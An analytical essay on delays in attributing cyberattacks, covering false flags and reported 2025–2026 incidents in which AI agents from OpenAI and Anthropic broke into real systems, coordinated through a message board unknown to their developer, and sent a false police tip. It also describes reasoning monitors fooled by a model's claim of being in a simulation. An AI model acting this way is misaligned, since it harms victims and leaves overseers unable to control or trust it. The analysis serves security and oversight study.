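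Montenegro is the exception because the attackers supplied the new evidence. The Cuba ransomware gang's claim of responsibility helped to correct Montenegro's mistake in 2022, whereas the Cyber Caliphate's claim had misled France in 2015. A ransomware gang can support its claim by publishing the files it stole, but the Cyber Caliphate's slogans proved only that the hackers controlled TV5Monde's accounts. Cuba's claim covered only part of the attack, though, and did not settle whether anyone had hired the gang.

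Investigators outside the original inquiry also helped. FireEye was not bound by the French authorities' first theory, and Recorded Future published its warning while other companies were still finding resemblances to older code. But outsiders are less independent than they look if they all use the same evidence. Trend Micro could not settle the question from the traces that ANSSI had collected. Teams that compare the same malware with the same libraries of old code can all be fooled by the same forgery. Kaspersky avoided this by visiting a victim.

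Whether officials have already made a public accusation also seems to matter. The Pentagon's inquiry was secret from its early stages, although a technical publication reported on it on 13 February, according to an FBI memo. Hamre had no earlier accusation to contradict when he told reporters, the day before the FBI served its warrants, that he saw no evidence of a tie to Iraq. In Montenegro, the agency that had accused Russia stood by its claim while other officials moved away from it. The agency may have been protecting its reputation, or it may have had unpublished intelligence.

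Michael Vatis, who led the FBI centre that coordinated the Solar Sunrise inquiry, told senators the inquiry showed that investigators should make no assumptions until they had enough facts (Vatis (1999), in *NIPC Cyber Threat Assessment, October 1999*). Earlier that year, he had told them that a president might order a military response to a strategic cyberattack, but only with an "adequate factual foundation" (Vatis (1999), in *Statement for the Record*).

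Officials may be less patient after a more damaging attack. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes a tabletop exercise in which the NSA had not yet identified the source of a severe attack. Some players wanted to blame Russia publicly and begin retaliating anyway, and one said, "We should be willing to jump the gun." Others thought they could do little until the attribution was definite. Players also worried that a long wait would fail to deter Russia from going further.

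### False flags and time

A false flag is usually most persuasive at first, because the attacker wants the planted clue to be found. The TV5Monde slogans were on screen within minutes, while investigators took weeks to find the Russian malware. A government that waits a month therefore loses little and may get past the period when the deception works best. Waiting doesn't help, though, if analysts spend the month collecting more planted clues.

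Suppose analysts put the chance of North Korean responsibility for Olympic Destroyer at 30% before examining the header. If only Lazarus could have produced that header, finding it makes them practically certain. If one in five other attackers would have forged it, the chance is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68%, below the 80% that the government in the earlier examples needed before retaliating. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of the clue depended on how likely other attackers were assumed to be to forge it, and months of looking for more matching headers would not have tested that assumption.

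Davis and colleagues argue that if investigators come to treat one technical clue like DNA evidence, sophisticated attackers will focus on faking it. The people behind the Cloud Atlas spying campaign, for example, apparently spoke Russian, but they left Arabic text and Hindi characters in their tools and used a document written on a Spanish speaker's computer. Kamluk said that, as far as Kaspersky knew, nobody had used the Rich header for attribution before the Olympic attackers faked it.

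Only intelligence agencies can expose some deceptions. In 2019 British and American agencies revealed that Turla, a hacking group linked to the Russian government, had used Iranian hackers' methods to attack targets in 35 countries, which made Iran look responsible. Coda Story quotes the researcher Alexander Klimburg as saying that unmasking such operations costs agencies a lot. A government that knows about a false flag may therefore keep quiet, and other victims may go on suspecting the wrong country however long they wait.

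### Mistakes that nobody found

These four cases show that investigators sometimes correct a wrong first suspicion when given more time, but not how often, because a wrong attribution that nobody has corrected looks the same as a right one. If the first suspicion was wrong in five cases, investigators corrected 80% of the mistakes. If it was wrong in 40, they corrected 10%.

The mistakes in these four cases were probably also easier to find than most. All four attacks were noticed quickly and drew many investigators. A small company that finds a spy in its network may hire one firm and accept its conclusion without a second opinion. Mistakes that led to secret retaliation would be even harder to find, because outsiders would not know whom the government had blamed or what it had done.

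Researchers could better estimate how often the first suspect is wrong by collecting cases that were later settled by something other than forensic comparison, such as a confession, a conviction or captured equipment, and recording whom officials first suspected in each. Unlike a list of famous errors, this sample would include first suspicions that turned out to be right. The cases would still not be typical, since police rarely catch foreign intelligence officers.

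## Delay as cover for an unidentified actor, including an AI

Critics of slow attribution say it protects whoever carried out the attack. How much it protects them depends on what the victim knows at the time, so it helps to divide the delay into three periods.

### Three periods of cover

An intruder is safest before anyone notices it, because nobody is trying to stop it. This period, called the dwell time, had a median of 122 days in Mandiant's espionage cases. Once the victim discovers the intrusion, the intruder may lose its access, but until the victim knows who the intruder is, nobody can punish it and its other intrusions can continue. If the victim blames the wrong party, investigators have less reason to keep looking, and any retaliation hits somebody else.

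Intruders get different amounts and kinds of cover. The Russian officers caught outside the OPCW had almost none. The TV5Monde hackers went unnoticed for 75 days, and then jihadists were blamed for about two months. WannaCry's ransom demand revealed the attack, so its makers' seven months of cover all came after discovery.

A victim can expel an intruder without knowing who it is. In December 2020 CISA told federal agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' software 23 days before any official American statement named a country. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, also removed an intruder before identifying it in July 2026. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered trace of the intruder to 9 July and its entry into the company's production systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure*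 (2026) attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system", meaning software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out its own steps towards a goal. Nobody worked out that the agents belonged to OpenAI until 20 July. The agents were inside the production systems for about two of the 11 days between the first trace and the identification.

An intruder may lose access well before it is publicly identified, because victims can remove it without knowing who it is. Suppose an intruder is inside ten companies' networks. One company finds it on day 100, removes it by day 104 and publishes what to look for. Six others remove it by day 134, and the last three never check. A government names the culprit on day 250. If nobody had removed the intruder, it would have had 10 × 150 = 1,500 days of access after day 100, counting each network separately. Instead it had 4 + (6 × 34) + (3 × 150)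 = 658 days, or 44%. About two thirds of those 658 days came from the three companies that never checked, and naming the culprit earlier would not have helped them unless the announcement prompted them to look.

Identifying the attacker still matters for punishment, and it can also help stop an attacker that is an AI. State hackers often continue after a government names them, as Russia's GRU has for years. But a company can shut down an AI running on its own computers as soon as it knows what the AI is doing.

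### WikiSaudiLeaks, 2015

People have stayed unidentified for much longer than any AI is known to have. In May 2015 a group calling itself the Yemen Cyber Army said it had broken into Saudi Arabia's foreign ministry. The ministry acknowledged a limited attack, and in June WikiLeaks began publishing the stolen documents as the "Saudi Cables". A Yemeni culprit was plausible because Saudi Arabia was then fighting a war in Yemen, but by the end of June Vice had reported evidence that the group was Iranian.

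Investigators call the case WikiSaudiLeaks. More than eight and a half years after the hack, *Attributing digital covert action* (2024) still described it as a case that had evaded attribution. The study treats the leak as part of a larger campaign of intrusions, deception and disinformation, and tries to attribute each component separately. Using previously unpublished findings from the security firms BAE Systems and CrowdStrike, it attributes at least one component to Iranian intelligence, but not the whole operation.

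Leaking the documents revealed the hack, so from then on the hackers relied on doubt about who they were. Reporters suspected Iran within about five weeks, and it is hard to say how much the remaining doubt helped the hackers. The stolen documents stayed useful. In July 2015 Iranian news outlets used a forged cable to accuse the UN's investigator of human rights in Iran of taking a Saudi bribe.

The campaign had a likely state sponsor, a public claim of responsibility and a large body of leaked material, yet it went more than eight years without a full attribution. A long delay therefore doesn't by itself suggest anything unusual about the intruder, such as that it was an AI.

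### How long the AI incidents took

In most of the AI incidents made public so far, the company that ran the model noticed first. In mid-September 2025, in the best-known early case, Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models to spy on about 30 organisations. The hackers had left most of the work to the AI. Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, banned the accounts and notified victims, and in November it publicly blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. It did not say when the campaign began, so the full delay was at least the two months between discovery and announcement.

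No human told the agents to break in during the 2026 incidents. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one of them from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the Australian government. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past runs. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office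 learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. The government made the breach public on 24 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that day that the prime minister had criticised OpenAI's response.

The Services Australia breach went undetected for 83 days, but the government learned who was responsible as soon as it learned of the breach, because the same email disclosed both. The government still needed another two weeks to confirm the facts, pass the news upwards and prepare an announcement. Some of its staff worried that OpenAI would go public first.

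A false tip to the Philadelphia police took almost as long to trace. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it through the force's website on unsolved murders, leaving the name and contact fields empty. The message, sent on 18 July, read, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed that the sender had seen a person matching the description in the area. Anthropic discovered this more than two months later, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), and warned the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The tip doesn't seem to have diverted any detectives, but the police had the message all along and could not tell from it that there was no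 witness.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after warning the police. The report covers four kinds of behaviour, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. It left out the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders can't work out the delay for most of these cases.

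Anthropic had already reported more serious intrusions in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the tests it describes, Claude had to break into invented companies and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open, and it broke into three real organisations. Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It found all three intrusions by the next day and began notifying the victims on 27 July. The earliest intrusion dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

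That search missed a set of runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January, while preparing material for an outside review.

| Incident | Who noticed the intrusion first | Start to developer's discovery | Start to public attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim | 11 days | 12 days |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | At most 54 days | 97 days |
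| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | More than 2 months | 83 days |
| Earliest of the first three Claude intrusions, April 2026 | Anthropic | About 3 months | 3 to 4 months |
| Fourth Claude intrusion, January 2026 | Anthropic | 6 to 8 months | 7 to 8 months |

These lags are shorter than those for most state operations, and the last stage is especially short. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach the day after it realised what had happened, and Anthropic published six days after finding its first three intrusions. Neither company had to consult allies or protect a spy. The Medicare case took longer, about six weeks from OpenAI's internal record to the Australian announcement. However, the table includes only cases in which a developer eventually recognised its own model.

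The individual runs were also brief. Each Claude intrusion took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had kept any access to the Medicare portal. The months of delay therefore gave those runs little further freedom. The delay mainly allowed the conditions that had produced the runs to persist. If Anthropic had noticed the January intrusion at the time, it might have discovered that its partner's tests were connected to the internet, and done so before three more models attacked real organisations in the same way.

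Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*, dates the attacks by OpenAI's agents on the company's own infrastructure to 8–19 July, so the agents were active there for up to six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI had tried to stop related activity on 4 July by revoking credentials and repairing a flaw, but four days later the agents found another way to communicate with one another. Removing an intruder from one system may achieve little if nobody identifies the source of the intrusions.

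None of these incidents led a government to retaliate. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it now has more reason to pass AI safety legislation. The White House told AI companies to secure their systems. Once officials knew that an American company's product was responsible, they treated it as a regulatory matter.

### Why an AI could be harder to identify

Hugging Face knew almost at once that an AI had attacked it, but not who was responsible. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company was unsure which model had powered the agents, or whether it was a hosted model whose safeguards someone had broken or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Both possibilities suggest that a person had set the AI to work, but the attack actually came from an AI company's own training programme.

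On Lin's three levels, knowing that an AI carried out an attack identifies what was in the place of the person at the keyboard, but not which party is responsible. AI agents did most of the work in both the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in 2025 and the Hugging Face breach. The party responsible for the campaign was a state-sponsored group, and the party responsible for the breach was a company that didn't know what its software was doing.

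An AI without a sponsor would also leave investigators without much of the evidence they normally use. A new model has no past campaigns to compare with an attack. Claude got into its victims' systems with basic techniques such as trying weak passwords, which thousands of human hackers also use. Such an AI would have no government behind it, so there would be no agency for spies to infiltrate and no ambassador to question. Reasoning from motive could also mislead investigators. A break-in at a health insurance portal looks like the work of criminals seeking patient records or a foreign intelligence service seeking officials' secrets, but the agent was collecting figures on medical spending.

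Investigators may also leave the real attacker off their list of suspects. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) uses a standard classification of attackers as states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders. An AI that attacks without anyone directing it to fits none of these categories well. The closest is probably a well-meaning insider who makes a damaging mistake.

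An invented example shows how much the starting list matters. Suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that a rival state carried out an attack, a 38% chance that criminals did, and a 2% chance that an AI did so without a sponsor. They then find that nothing in the attack matches any known group. If that happens in 90% of attacks by AIs without sponsors and 15% of other attacks, the chance of an AI rises to

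(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.15) = 0.018 / 0.165, or about 11%.

The rival state is still the main suspect, with a probability of about 55%. If the investigators had initially assigned the AI a probability of zero, no evidence could have raised it.

A rival is likely to be the default suspect in a real case too, as Iraq was for Solar Sunrise, and the public may accept weaker evidence against a rival than against an ally. This makes the period of misattribution the most worrying one when the attacker is an AI. A wrongly accused state will deny responsibility, but its denial is weak evidence of innocence because guilty states also deny responsibility.

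### Why an AI could be easier to identify

An AI that runs on its developer's computers leaves a record that investigators of state hackers almost never get. Anthropic could read each step Claude had taken and the reasoning it had written down. Once the company started looking, it found three intrusions in about a day, while the formal accusation against the GRU over the Bundestag hack took five years. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no other case as serious as the first four.

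Hackers who rent a model from a provider leave accounts behind, so Anthropic could ban the accounts it found in 2025. An AI running elsewhere would still need computers that somebody owns or pays for. Police could subpoena the billing records, but they would face the same obstacles as when tracing an internet address.

These records help only if the company looks at them. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Fortune (2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that by then Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI made the connection almost by accident on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found during an internal investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. In September The News International's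 *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) reported that independent investigators had traced earlier probing of the site to OpenAI's agents, which had also taken over two users' accounts.

Automated monitoring may shorten the delay, though it can fail. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the intrusions. One type, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have missed the most worrying run, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

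A complete record also doesn't settle why an AI did something. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong and concluded that the models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the targets were real. The company knew which machine and model were responsible, but it still changed its account of the intent within six weeks.

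Developers also have a reason to delay that victims don't. The victim of a state's attack usually controls the announcement, but when an AI attacks, its developer may know first, and the announcement will embarrass it. Nolan (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees acknowledged that they had known for weeks. OpenAI also took four weeks to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it internally. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking the facts, but the victim could not repair the flaw in the meantime.

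AI may speed up investigations. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and reconstruct about 17,600 recorded actions, and it published its first account three days after shutting the intruder out. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the analysis of malicious software. It then ran GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own computers. The company now advises others to have such a model ready before an attack.

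This helped Hugging Face work out how the attack had happened, but identifying the culprit required information that only OpenAI had. AI tools may therefore shorten the early technical stages more than the later ones. Lohn examined dozens of features of cyber conflict, including the difficulty of quick attribution, and expects AI to improve some, worsen others and leave others unchanged.

### Months of lag and the growth of AI capabilities

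AI systems change a lot during an attribution delay of several months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025.

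At that rate, a lag of *m* months corresponds to growth by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/3.6.

| Lag | Example | Growth in the length of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | Hugging Face, first trace to identification | 7% |
| 97 days | Medicare, breach to public attribution | 1.8 times |
| 5 months | SolarWinds, discovery to formal attribution | 2.6 times |
| 19 months | SolarWinds, start of the intrusion (by GAO's first date) to formal attribution | 39 times |

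The table applies today's pace to past attribution delays, so the SolarWinds rows show what an equally slow attribution would mean now. The last row also assumes the pace will hold for 19 months, which is not guaranteed.

The 39-fold growth in METR's figures comes from companies releasing new models, which defenders also get. A finished model stays as it is, so a hidden AI doesn't become 39 times more capable while investigators look for it. The time horizon also measures success at software tasks, many of them unrelated to hacking, and doesn't measure the ability to avoid discovery.

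A delay in detecting one model's activity can still help later models. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. On 11 June the company started training a new experimental model, which it described as "highly persistent". This model could use the earlier agents' notes. The Hugging Face breach followed a month later. If somebody had understood what was happening in May, the newer model would not have started with those notes.

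Investigators can also misjudge what AI could do at the time of an attack. When investigating a 19-month-old intrusion, they might rule out an AI acting alone because the public models of that time could not have managed it, even though AI companies had stronger unreleased models. They could also make the opposite mistake by judging an old attack by what current models can do. The longer the delay, the more carefully they would need to establish which models existed at the time of the attack.

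### Whether an AI has hidden behind a false accusation

No rogue AI is known to have escaped blame because the victim attributed its intrusion to someone else. Hugging Face correctly said that an AI had attacked it. Services Australia learned of the breach and the culprit at the same time. The two Claude victims that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they had blamed nobody. Anthropic found that Claude didn't try to conceal evidence in any of the four intrusions, and that each run pursued only the task it had been given. OpenAI's agents are a more worrying example because they cooperated through a message board that the company didn't know about, but no published account suggests that they tried to make another party look guilty.

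A successful case would be hard to recognise because it would look like an ordinary intrusion attributed to a state. The developers' reviews are a partial check, since they examine records of what the AI did. If one of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts had contained an intrusion that some government had blamed on Russia or China, the company would have had a good chance of finding it. But the review covers only the company's internal records, so it could not find an AI running on someone else's computers.

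Before accusing a rival it suspects, a government could ask the main AI companies to run the same kind of search, checking their logs for the victim's systems. A match would probably settle who had done it and could prevent a serious mistake. A report of no match would be weaker evidence, because Anthropic's own first search took only a day and missed an intrusion, and a company might hesitate to admit responsibility during an international standoff. Foreign companies might not answer at all.
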